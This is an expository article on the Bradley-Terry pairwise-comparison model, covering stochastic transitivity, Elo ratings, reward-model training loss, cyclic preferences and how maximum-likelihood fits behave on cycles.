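# Stochastic transitivity in the Bradley-Terry model, and what the model does with cyclic preferences

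## Pairwise comparisons, scores and cycles

The Bradley-Terry model is a statistical model of choices between two items, such as chess players, wines, or answers written by a language model. The data are a list of pairs and the winner of each. The model gives each item a single number, its score, and predicts every choice from the difference between the two scores. Chess organisations rate players with a close relative of the model, the Elo system. AI developers use the model to train reward models, which are networks that grade a language model's answers so that further training can improve them.

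Pairwise choices can form a cycle, which no set of scores can describe because numbers always fall in an order. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, each option beats one rival and loses to the other. Groups of people sometimes choose between answers or candidates in the same circular way. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to their choices will usually still return a score for each item, and a reader can't detect the cycle from the scores alone.

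### The formula

The comparison probability p_ij is the probability that a choice between items i and j goes to i. Leaving ties aside, p_ij + p_ji = 1. If 41 of 50 raters pick answer A over answer B, the natural estimate of p_AB is 0.82. The split may come from raters who disagree with each other or from raters who waver, and the comparison probability does not distinguish between the two. *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak, 1958) starts from the observation that a person offered the same options twice does not always choose the same way, even when nothing relevant seems to have changed.

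In its ratio form the Bradley-Terry model gives each item a positive strength w and sets

p_ij = w_i / (w_i + w_j).

Taking the logarithm of the strength as the score, s_i = ln w_i, gives the logistic form:

p_ij = σ(s_i − s_j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Equivalently, the log odds of a pair, ln(p_ij / p_ji), equal the margin s_i − s_j. Predictions depend only on margins, so adding 5 to every score changes none of them. Users of the model therefore fix the zero point by convention.

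*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example with three responses, here called A, B and C, with strengths 9, 2 and 1. Their scores are ln 9 ≈ 2.20, ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and ln 1 = 0. Under the model, A beats B with probability 9/11 ≈ 0.82, B beats C with probability 2/3, and A beats C with probability 9/10. The log odds of A beating B (1.50) and of B beating C (0.69) add up to the log odds of A beating C (2.20, allowing for rounding).

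Ernst Zermelo published the formula in 1929 as a way to rate chess players from tournament results, and called the w's "playing strengths". Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it independently in 1952. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived it from the axiom that the relative chance of picking one item over another should not depend on which other items are available. Some writers therefore call it the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) collect about two dozen derivations in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. They also compare the model with L. L. Thurstone's older one, which uses the normal curve instead of the logistic curve, and note that in practice the two usually give very similar fits.

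### Elo ratings and reward models

Fitting the model normally means maximum likelihood: finding the scores under which the observed choices are most probable. The Elo system does this one game at a time. After a game between i and j, with y = 1 if i won and y = 0 if i lost, the ratings change by

R_i ← R_i + K(y − p_ij) and R_j ← R_j − K(y − p_ij).

The constant K sets the step size, and *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) gives its usual value as 32. Elo ratings are also scaled so that a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. A player rated 1,600 therefore has a 76% chance of beating a player rated 1,400. With K at 32, the loser gives up about 8 points to the winner if the favourite wins, and about 24 if the underdog wins.

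Each Elo update is a step uphill on the Bradley-Terry likelihood of the latest result. The log-likelihood of a single game is y ln p_ij + (1 − y) ln(1 − p_ij). With p_ij = σ(s_i − s_j), its slope is y − p_ij with respect to s_i and p_ij − y with respect to s_j. Elo changes the two ratings in proportion to these slopes, with the change of scale absorbed into K. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, describe the rule as stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size. They prove, for a version that caps the ratings, that if results follow a Bradley-Terry model, the ratings averaged over time come close to the true scores. The averaging is needed because the steps never shrink, so a player's current rating keeps fluctuating.

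The equivalence does not hold for Elo's original version, which used the normal curve. *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) points out that the corresponding gradient step in Thurstone's model has an extra factor that depends on the margin, which Elo's rule left out. Almost everyone now uses the logistic curve, so the difference is mostly of historical interest.

Reward modelling uses the same likelihood with a different source of scores. A rater reads a prompt and two responses and picks one. If r is the reward that the network gives each response, the Bradley-Terry probability of the rater's pick is σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), and the training loss for that comparison is its negative logarithm:

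loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response's reward is higher by 2, and 2.13 when it is lower by 2. Minimising the total loss over a dataset is again maximum likelihood, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) explains. Each comparison raises the chosen reward and lowers the rejected one in proportion to 1 − σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is Elo's y − p_ij for a win.

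A reward model differs from a chess rating list in two ways. First, a network computes the reward from the text of the prompt and response, so it can score responses that nobody has compared. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a Bradley-Terry model whose scores are a shared function of the item's features. Second, raters compare responses only within a prompt, so the loss does not determine whether a reward of 3 on one prompt is better than a reward of 1 on another. Public leaderboards of language models often use the plain Bradley-Terry model, with each language model as one item.

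### Transitivity when choices are noisy

A fixed preference is transitive if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If it is also complete, meaning that it ranks every pair, and the set of options is finite, one can give each option a number so that the preferred option in any pair has the higher number.

Transitivity needs a different definition when comparisons are probabilistic, because A may beat B on Monday and lose on Tuesday. Several definitions exist, differing in strictness. Suppose A beats B with probability p_AB = 0.7 and B beats C with probability p_BC = 0.8. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that p_AC be at least 1/2. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires p_AC to be at least the smaller of p_AB and p_BC, which is 0.7. Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least the larger, which is 0.8. Each definition applies its condition to all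 items i, j and k for which p_ij and p_jk are both at least 1/2.

Linear stochastic transitivity concerns where the probabilities come from. It holds if there are scores and a single increasing function F such that p_ij = F(s_i − s_j) for every pair. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which F is the logistic curve, and it leaves no freedom at all over the third pair: odds of 7 to 3 and 4 to 1 multiply to 28 to 3, so p_AC has to be 0.903. (Thurstone's normal curve would make it 0.914.)

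| p_AC, given p_AB = 0.7 and p_BC = 0.8 | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Linear, for some F | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | no | no | no | no | no |
| 0.60 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| 0.75 | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| 0.85 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 0.903 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The value 0.85 satisfies the linear condition because some increasing function F fits it, for example one that maps margins of 1, 2 and 3 to 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85. Such a function nearly always exists when there are only three items. The condition is harder to satisfy with more items, since the same F has to fit every pair.

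Shah and colleagues' *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) notes that the weak, moderate and strong conditions are nested, so whatever satisfies a stricter one also satisfies the looser ones. If A is "ahead of" B when it wins at least half the time, then weak stochastic transitivity means that "ahead of" is transitive, as *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains. The strong condition adds that when A is ahead of B and B is ahead of C, A's lead over C is at least as big as either of those two leads. According to Cattelan's *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models both satisfy the strong condition, which follows from giving each item one score.

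In the top row of the table, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 60% of the time. This is a majority cycle, also called a Condorcet cycle, and it violates even the weakest transitivity condition.

### Cycles by chance

Suppose a rater compares each of the three pairs once and picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. These three choices are very weak evidence that the rater's preferences are circular. Under the Bradley-Terry strengths 9, 2 and 1 from earlier, independent choices produce this cycle with probability 9/11 × 2/3 × 1/10 ≈ 0.055. The opposite cycle is equally likely, with probability 2/11 × 1/3 × 9/10. About one set of three choices in nine is therefore cyclic, although the underlying probabilities satisfy every condition in the table. For three evenly matched items, the proportion is one in four.

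Hamilton and colleagues explain that the Bradley-Terry model can be derived by requiring the two directions of a cycle to be equally likely for every three items. So the model allows cycles in the data, provided that they are noise and favour neither direction. *Multialternative Neural Decision Processes* (2020) similarly defines a choice rule as transitive when noise alone accounts for the cycles in its choices.

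A majority cycle is a property of the choice probabilities, so it may not appear in a single set of choices. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. If each pair is compared once, independently, the three choices follow the cycle 8/27 of the time (30%), form the reverse cycle 1/27 of the time (4%), and are transitive the remaining two thirds of the time. Seeing no cycle in the choices is therefore poor evidence that the probabilities contain none. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) similarly point out that, with three alternatives, decision procedures that involve randomness give transitive choices most of the time, so a low count of cycles does not show that people hold fixed transitive preferences.

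Repeating each comparison usually makes it possible to tell a real cycle from one produced by chance. With 101 independent choices per pair, the observed majorities will reproduce the 2/3 cycle more than 99 times in 100, while the strengths 9, 2 and 1 will practically never yield a majority cycle. Repetition helps less when items are nearly tied. If three items are exactly even, the observed majorities form a cycle a quarter of the time for any odd number of choices per pair, so collecting more data does not reduce that fraction.

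### Cycles from consistent people

Real majority cycles do not require anyone to be confused. Take three raters who each have a firm ranking of three answers:

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. If we draw a rater at random for each comparison, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, and Munos and colleagues use a version of it to show that pooled human feedback can be intransitive even when every human is consistent.

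*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) observes that the cycle survives an unequal split as long as each type of rater makes up less than half of the population. With shares of 45%, 30% and 25% for the three rankings above, A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and C beats A 55% of the time. Once more than half of the raters share one ranking, that ranking determines the winner of every pair and the cycle disappears. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, cite this kind of disagreement as their reason for not using scores when they pick the best AI systems from the votes of a mixed population.

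The same arithmetic can apply to one person. Someone whose ranking shifts between the three rows from day to day will have cyclic comparison probabilities without ever holding a cyclic preference. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober therefore argue in *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) that breaking weak stochastic transitivity does not prove that a person's preferences are intransitive. They re-examined Amos Tversky's 1969 data and more than 20 other studies of intransitive choice in humans and animals, and concluded that unambiguous evidence was still lacking. This dispute matters much less for a Bradley-Terry fit than for psychology, because only the pooled probabilities enter the likelihood, whatever caused the cycle.

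Cycles can also arise without disagreement between rankings. Cattelan mentions items with several aspects of interest, where a different aspect decides each comparison. Munos and colleagues give an example with no disagreement at all. Three language models produce responses whose quality is fixed on a single scale, and the better response always wins. The first model produces responses of quality 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, the second 1, 6 or 8, and the third 3, 5 or 7. The first model then beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. A score for each response fully describes this situation, but a single score for each model cannot reproduce the cycle.

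## Why one score per item forces strong stochastic transitivity

Any model with one score per item, and one rule for turning margins into probabilities, satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. The proof takes three steps and shows that scores cannot reproduce a cycle like the one in the last example. It also rules out many preferences that contain no cycle but fail this condition.

### The proof

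Suppose that p_ij = F(s_i − s_j) for every pair, where F is strictly increasing. Swapping the two items must turn p_ij into 1 − p_ij, so F(0) = 1/2. Now take any three items i, j and k with p_ij and p_jk both at least 1/2.

1. Since F is strictly increasing and F(0) = 1/2, a probability of at least 1/2 means a margin of at least zero. So s_i − s_j ≥ 0 and s_j − s_k ≥ 0.
2. The outer margin is the sum of the two inner ones: s_i − s_k = (s_i − s_j) + (s_j − s_k). Neither inner margin is negative, so the outer margin is at least as large as either.
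3. A larger margin gives a larger probability. So p_ik is at least as large as both p_ij and p_jk, which is the strong condition.

For example, if three chess players have Elo ratings of 1,600, 1,500 and 1,400, each 100-point lead gives the higher-rated player a 64% chance of winning, and the first player's 200-point lead over the third gives a 76% chance.

The proof uses only the facts that F is increasing and is the same for every pair, so the result covers the Bradley-Terry model, both versions of Elo, and Thurstone's model with equal variances. In Thurstone's model, each item makes a normally distributed impression and the stronger impression wins; equal variances means that all items' impressions vary equally. The result also covers a version mentioned in *To stay discovered* (Aldous and Kolesnik, 2018) that uses the Cauchy curve, which approaches 0 and 1 much more slowly than the logistic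 curve.

For rock-paper-scissors, the first step already produces a contradiction. If rock beats scissors more than half the time, then s_rock > s_scissors. If scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, then s_scissors > s_paper and s_paper > s_rock. This gives s_rock > s_rock, which is impossible. The same argument rules out cycles of any length, even if each win probability is only 51%. It also works if one of the three pairs in rock-paper-scissors is an exact tie. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) counts that case as intransitive too.

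Exact ties aside, the strong condition is equivalent to one that is often easier to picture, that the items can be ordered so that a higher item does at least as well as a lower one against every opponent. Aldous and Kolesnik prove the equivalence because they could not find a published proof. It is easy to show that such an order implies the strong condition. Suppose A is above B and B is above C. Then A does at least as well against C as B does, so p_AC ≥ p_BC. Similarly, B does at least as well against A as C does, so p_AC ≥ p_AB. A model that satisfies the strong condition therefore cannot represent a chess player who is weaker than a rival overall but does better than the rival against one particular opponent.

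### How much more Bradley-Terry requires

Strong stochastic transitivity only sets a minimum for p_AC, while the Bradley-Terry model determines its exact value from p_AB and p_BC. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the odds of A beating C are 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, so p_AC must be about 0.845.

Thurstone's model and the Cauchy version also allow only one value, but not the same one:

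| p_AB | p_BC | Strong condition: p_AC at least | Bradley-Terry | Thurstone | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.692 | 0.694 | 0.683 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.845 | 0.853 | 0.808 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.909 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.988 | 0.995 | 0.949 |

The three curves give similar odds for close matches and very different odds for lopsided ones. In the bottom row, the odds on A are 81 to 1 under Bradley-Terry, about 190 to 1 under Thurstone and about 18.5 to 1 under the Cauchy curve. So a set of probabilities can fail to fit the Bradley-Terry model because the logistic curve has the wrong shape, even if the preferences are not cyclic in the ordinary sense.

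Spearing, Tawn and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data*, give the third probability as a closed formula:

p_ik = p_ij p_jk / (1 + 2 p_ij p_jk − p_ij − p_jk).

The denominator equals p_ij p_jk + (1 − p_ij)(1 − p_jk), which leads to an interpretation that Hamilton and colleagues credit to Thomas Jech (1983). Suppose A and C never meet, so we have to compare them through B. If A beats B and B beats C, we count a win for A over C. If both results go the other way, we count a win for C. If the results are mixed, we leave the trial undecided. With both probabilities at 0.7, A wins 49% of trials, C wins 9%, and 42% are undecided, so A's share of the decided trials is 0.49/0.58 = 0.845. Jech claimed that this was the only correct way to compare teams in an incomplete tournament, which Hamilton and colleagues call "a little bold".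 Thurstone's model is also consistent but gives a different answer.

As Spearing and colleagues point out, the formula has to give the same result whichever intermediate item is used. If A also beats a fourth item D 60% of the time, and D beats C 60% of the time, then the formula gives A a 0.692 probability of beating C when applied through D, but 0.845 when applied through B. The Bradley-Terry model therefore cannot fit these four probabilities, regardless of how often A beats C. The model cannot represent an advantage specific to one pair, and Spearing and colleagues expect such advantages in baseball because teams adapt their strategy to the opponent.

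### The product rule and the cycle sum

I. J. Good derived the Bradley-Terry model in 1955 from a rule about odds. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the motivating idea is that if j beats k more often than it beats l, then any other item i should also beat k more often than l. A simple way to guarantee this is to let odds multiply:

(p_ij / p_ji) × (p_jk / p_kj) = p_ik / p_ki.

Clearing the fractions gives what Luce and Suppes called the product rule in 1965:

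p_ij p_jk p_ki = p_ik p_kj p_ji.

The left side is the probability that three independent comparisons form the cycle in which i beats j, j beats k and k beats i. The right side is the probability of the reverse cycle. Setting them equal is the requirement from the first section that noise favour neither direction. This requirement is far stronger than the idea that motivated it, which is that an opponent who is weaker for one item is weaker for all. Thurstone's model also guarantees that, but it does not generally satisfy the equation.

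Hamilton and colleagues note that other fields use the same rule under different names, including "arbitrage free". If we treat odds as exchange rates, a trader who goes round a loop of currencies should end with the amount they started with. In the Condorcet example, each of the three answers beats the next with probability 2/3, so the odds at each step are 2 to 1 and one trip round the loop multiplies the trader's money by 8.

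Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Write ℓ_ij for the log odds ln(p_ij / p_ji), so that ℓ_ji = −ℓ_ij. The product rule then becomes

ℓ_ij + ℓ_jk + ℓ_ki = 0.

The left side is the cycle sum of the loop through i, j and k, and cycle sums for longer loops are defined the same way. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that Bradley-Terry scores reproduce a set of probabilities exactly if and only if the cycle sum is zero on every loop of the comparison graph. The result assumes that the graph is connected, meaning that a chain of compared pairs links any two items, and that no probability is 0 or 1, which would make the log odds infinite.

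When each ℓ_ij equals s_i − s_j, the ℓ_ij around any cycle sum to zero, because each score in the cycle is added once and subtracted once.

For the converse, suppose every cycle sum is zero. We pick any item as a reference and give it a score of 0. To score another item i, we follow any path of compared pairs from i to the reference and add up the log odds along the way. Every path gives the same total, because going out along one path and back along another makes a closed trip, which consists of cycles and retraced steps that each add up to zero. Now take any compared pair i and j. One path from i to the reference goes first to j and then along j's path, so s_i = ℓ_ij + s_j. This gives s_i − s_j = ℓ_ij, which is the Bradley-Terry model. The scores are unique apart from the choice of zero point, because the log odds determine every margin.

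The cycle sum can be nonzero even without a majority cycle. It is 3 ln 2 ≈ 2.08 for the Condorcet example, which has a majority cycle. For p_AB = 0.7, p_BC = 0.8 and p_AC = 0.85, which satisfy the strong condition, it is 0.85 + 1.39 − 1.73 ≈ 0.50. These preferences are not circular in the ordinary sense, since A is clearly best and C is clearly worst. They still have a nonzero cyclic component, so no Bradley-Terry scores reproduce all three probabilities.

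We can also use the criterion to count the conditions the model places on the probabilities. If raters compare every pair of n items, there are n(n − 1)/2 log odds, but the scores supply only n − 1 free numbers. The probabilities must therefore meet (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 independent conditions, which is one condition for three items and 36 for ten. When every pair has data, it is enough to check the triangles that contain one chosen reference item. When some pairs are missing, the smallest loop may be longer than a triangle, as in the example with bridges B and D. If the graph has no loops, the model fits every set of probabilities perfectly, so we cannot detect misfit from the data.

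Zero cycle sums show that scores exist, but not that the scores measure quality. Xing gives the example of raters who systematically prefer concise answers or familiar formats. If each answer's format adds a fixed amount to its log odds against any rival, these amounts cancel around every cycle. The Bradley-Terry model then fits exactly, with scores that mix quality and format.

### From Bradley-Terry to weak transitivity

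*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) adds score-based models to the nested conditions from the first section. The full chain runs from Bradley-Terry through linear, strong and moderate to weak, and none of the implications works in reverse:

| Satisfies | Fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Bradley-Terry | p_AB = 0.7, p_BC = 0.7, p_AC = 0.75 |
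| Strong | Linear | four items, below |
| Moderate | Strong | p_AB = 0.9, p_BC = 0.6, p_AC = 0.7 |
| Weak | Moderate | p_AB = 0.9, p_BC = 0.9, p_AC = 0.6 |
| None | Weak | p_AB = 0.6, p_BC = 0.6, p_AC = 0.4 |

Under Bradley-Terry, p_AC in the top row would have to be 0.845, not 0.75. But an increasing function that maps a margin of 1 to 0.70 and a margin of 2 to 0.75 fits all three numbers.

An example that satisfies strong but not linear stochastic transitivity needs a fourth item. Let p_AB = 0.7, p_BC = 0.6, p_CD = 0.6, p_AC = 0.75, p_BD = 0.8 and p_AD = 0.9. The strong condition holds for all four triples. Suppose these probabilities came from scores through a common increasing function F, with p_ij = F(s_i − s_j). Since p_AB is larger than p_CD, we would have s_A − s_B > s_C − s_D. Adding s_B − s_C to both sides gives s_A − s_C > s_B − s_D, so p_AC would have to be larger than p_BD, but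 it is smaller. The items have a clear order, and each does at least as well as those below it against every opponent, but no choice of scores and F produces these probabilities.

The example that satisfies moderate but not strong transitivity is of a kind that arises easily in practice. Let B be an answer with one obvious typo, A the same answer with the typo corrected, and C an unrelated answer of slightly lower quality. A is preferred to B 90% of the time, because the typo is their only difference and is easy to judge. Opinions are more divided when either is compared with C, because the answers are quite different. B is preferred to C 60% of the time, and correcting the typo raises this only to 70%. Strong transitivity would require A to be preferred to C at least 90% of the time.

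*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) restricts itself to linear stochastic transitivity when it ranks language models, and one reason to accept so much structure is statistical. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* studies estimation of the whole table of comparison probabilities. Under the strong condition, the best achievable error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n as the number of items n grows. The moderate and weak conditions do not allow meaningful estimation in the same setting. This makes sense for the weak condition because, once the order is known, it determines only which side of 1/2 each probability lies on, not how far away it is, so results for other pairs are little help in estimating the size of a given preference.

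### What each assumption contributes

One score per item does not guarantee strong stochastic transitivity if each pair has its own curve. Suppose p_ij = F_ij(s_i − s_j), where every F_ij is increasing and equals 1/2 at zero. The third step of the proof then fails, because a larger margin can give a smaller probability if the pair is harder to judge. Weak stochastic transitivity still holds, because the item with the higher score wins each pair more often than not. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) likewise traces the weak condition in the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models to the ordering of their scores.

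Xing gives an example based on raters with limited attention. Three responses, A, B and C, have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the log odds for each pair are the difference in reward times a multiplier that reflects how easily raters notice that difference. With multipliers of 0.4 for A against B, 2 for B against C and 0.2 for A against C, the log odds are 0.4, 2 and 0.4. So A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 88% and A beats C 60%. The majority favours the better response in every pair, but the cycle sum is 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2, so no Bradley-Terry scores fit. If the multiplier were the same for every pair, it would only rescale the rewards, and the model would fit exactly.

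The moderate condition holds if the pair-specific noise behaves like a distance. Let p_ij = F((s_i − s_j)/d_ij), where d_ij measures how hard the pair is to judge and d_ik is never more than d_ij + d_jk. Then

(s_i − s_k)/d_ik ≥ [(s_i − s_j) + (s_j − s_k)] / (d_ij + d_jk).

The fraction on the right lies between (s_i − s_j)/d_ij and (s_j − s_k)/d_jk, so it is at least the smaller of the two. Applying F gives the moderate condition.

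Thurstone's model with unequal variances is of this type, since the standard deviation of a difference obeys the same inequality. For example, suppose the impressions of A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 15.5. Then A beats B 84% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C 69% of the time. This breaks the strong condition even though each item has a single average quality, which is why the proof needed equal variances.

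Weak stochastic transitivity becomes strong when the same rule converts scores to probabilities for every pair, and that rule does not have to use the difference between scores. Suppose p_ij = G(s_i, s_j), where G is the same for all pairs, rises with the first score and falls with the second. If s_i ≥ s_j ≥ s_k, then p_ik ≥ p_jk because i scores at least as high as j, and p_ik ≥ p_ij because k scores no higher than j. *Is Complexity the Problem?* calls the existence of such a G simple scalability and derives the strong condition from it. If G depends only on the score difference, the linear condition also holds, and if G is the logistic function of that difference, so does the product rule.

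### Representing the majority order

A developer might not need accurate probabilities, only a reward that is higher for whichever response most people prefer. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, say that a reward captures a set of preferences if it does this for every pair, by any margin. They prove that, when no pair is tied, such a reward exists if and only if there is no majority cycle.

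If preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, no reward can fit them, because each response in the cycle would need a higher reward than itself. If there is no cycle, we can build a reward. We start with any response, move to one that beats it, and keep going. We never return to an earlier response, and there are finitely many, so we must reach one that nothing beats. We give that response the highest reward, remove it, and repeat with the rest, assigning a lower reward each time.

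Liu and colleagues also show that any majority cycle contains one of length three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. The same argument shortens any longer cycle, so checking every set of three responses is enough to detect whether a cycle exists.

When Liu and colleagues randomly draw the shares of the population that hold each of the six possible rankings of three responses, about 6% of the draws produce such a cycle. For larger numbers of responses, they prove a lower bound on the probability that the labellers' majorities contain a cycle. If at least three labellers each rank n responses independently, with every ranking equally likely, this probability is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n) for some positive constants c₁ and c₂, so it approaches one exponentially fast as n grows. They also prove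 a bound of the same form for the case where some responses are better than others. Here each labeller builds a ranking from the top down, picking each next response with probability proportional to its positive weight. The weights have to stay within a fixed range as n grows, and the constants depend on that range and on the number of labellers.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will, with high probability, fail to represent human preferences. The theorems support that conclusion for the majorities of a small panel, but not for the population the panel is drawn from. Under the second theorem's assumptions, a randomly drawn labeller prefers response i to response j with probability λ_i / (λ_i + λ_j), where λ_i is the weight of response i. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, so the population's comparison probabilities contain no cycle and a reward model could represent them perfectly.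 The cycles arise because a small panel's majority often differs from the population's when two responses have similar weights, and packing more responses into a fixed range of weights creates more such pairs. When every ranking is equally likely, all pairs in the population are exact ties.

We also learn little from the bound about small sets of responses. With three labellers, three responses and random rankings, the chance of a cycle is only 1 in 18. Real populations can have cycles that do not come from sampling, as with the three types of rater in the first section, but we can't tell from the theorems how often this happens.

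### Where the constraint applies

In a reward model, an item is a response to a particular prompt, and the constraint applies separately within each prompt. The network can rank one style of answer first for coding questions and last for poems without violating the constraint. A network of any size outputs one number per response, so its predictions for any three responses to the same prompt satisfy the product rule.

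The training data can conflict with the constraint only if the comparison graph has loops. If raters compare only one pair of responses for each prompt, the graph consists of isolated pairs, and freely chosen rewards could match any probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. A network might still fit badly because it must use the same parameters for all prompts, but not because of the cycle-sum criterion. With three or more compared responses per prompt, loops can appear and the data can contradict the model directly.

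Pooling different kinds of prompt can create a majority cycle, just as pooling consistent raters did in the first section. If chatbots A, B and C rank in that order on one kind of prompt, B, C, A on a second and C, A, B on a third, all with clear margins, a leaderboard that mixes the three kinds equally will contain a cycle. A Bradley-Terry model with separate scores for each kind of prompt could still fit exactly.

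A model that reads both responses together and outputs a probability for the pair does not have this constraint. In the proof, s_j cancelled in the second step because it was the same number whether j faced i or k. If the model's assessment of j can change with the opponent, that cancellation fails. Liu and colleagues note that such models can represent any set of pairwise preferences.

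## What maximum likelihood returns on a cycle

No scores can reproduce cyclic probabilities, but maximum likelihood still gives the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Those scores solve a system of equations, one per item.

### The fitting equations

Suppose raters compare items i and j n_ij times and pick i in k_ij of those comparisons. For a single choice, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to s_i is y − p_ij, as in the Elo update. Adding up the slopes over every choice that involves item i, and setting the total to zero, gives

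Σ_j k_ij = Σ_j n_ij p_ij.

The left side is the number of comparisons that item i won, and the right side is the number it would win on average if the scores were correct. So at the maximum, every item's expected wins equal its observed wins. Butler and Whelan (2000) credit this result to Stephen Fienberg in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*. In Elo terms, if we froze the ratings at the fitted values and went through all the games again, each player's gains and losses would cancel.

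These equations use only each item's total wins and the number of comparisons for each pair. If three choices form a cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A), reversing all three still leaves each item with one win and each pair with one comparison from those choices, so the fitted scores are the same whichever way the cycle runs.

The equations have no closed solution in general, but a simple procedure, which Zermelo published in 1929, solves them numerically. Start with any positive strengths and replace each one by

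w_i ← (total wins of i) / Σ_j [n_ij / (w_i + w_j)],

then repeat until the strengths settle. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, shows that the likelihood never falls from one round to the next.

### The balanced cycle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time, with 100 comparisons per pair. A wins 90 times against B and 10 times against C, for a total of 100 wins. B and C also win 100 each. If all three scores are equal, the model predicts 50 wins for each item against each opponent, which also totals 100. Equal scores therefore solve the fitting equations, which have at most one solution.

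The fitted probabilities don't depend on the strength of the cycle. If each item beats the next with probability q, its win rates against its two opponents are q and 1 − q, which add up to 1. Every item has the same total, so the model fits a probability of 1/2 to every pair, and each comparison adds −ln(1/2) = ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats to the loss. If q = 0.9, a model that could give each pair its own probability would predict 0.9 and have an average loss of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.325 nats.

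| Each item beats the next with probability | Fitted probability | Loss of the fit | Best possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.673 |
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.637 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 |

In the first row, raters have no preference between any two items. The model gives the same scores, predictions and loss here as it does for a cycle in which every result is certain. Someone who sees three equal scores and a loss of 0.693 can't tell the two cases apart without looking at each pair's win rate.

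Spearing and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors to argue that equal scores can describe players' overall skill correctly but predict individual pairings badly. Three players who always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively are equally skilled, by symmetry, but the prediction of 1/2 for each pairing "couldn't be more wrong". Still, no set of scores gives a lower loss. Equal scores are also the maximum likelihood fit for larger sets of items if every item wins exactly half of its comparisons.

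The Bradley-Terry model poorly explains a pure cycle, in which every result goes the same way round. The fitted scores have an average loss of ln 2, so they give N independent choices a joint probability of (1/2)^N. These scores maximize the likelihood, so any others give the data a lower probability. With three pairs and ten comparisons of each, the probability of a pure cycle in a given direction is at most 1 in 2^30, or about one in a billion, whatever the true scores are.

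In *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, Han, Lu and Xu (2026) argue more generally that purely cyclic outcomes are exponentially unlikely under every choice of Bradley-Terry strengths. Theory that assumes Bradley-Terry data may therefore not describe how fitting algorithms behave on a cycle. They tested a ring of 20 items with between 10 and 50 million wins on each link, all in the same direction around the ring. Zermelo's procedure converged slowly. A usually faster variant by Mark Newman diverged when it updated all the strengths at once, but converged when it updated them one at a time.

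The argument depends on repeated comparisons and a pure cycle. When raters compare each pair only once, as in the first section, chance alone often produces a cycle. A cycle with 60% majorities takes far more data to distinguish from chance than a pure one.

### When the estimates are finite

The fitting equations sometimes have no finite solution. Suppose the only data are one choice of A over B and one of B over C. A has won its only comparison and C has lost its only one, so moving the three scores further apart always makes the data more probable. The likelihood approaches 1 as the margins grow but never reaches it.

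Adding a single choice of C over A to one choice of A over B and one of B over C completes a cycle in which each item has one win and one loss. The maximum likelihood fit then gives all three items equal scores, and the predicted probability that A is chosen over B falls from near certainty to 1/2.

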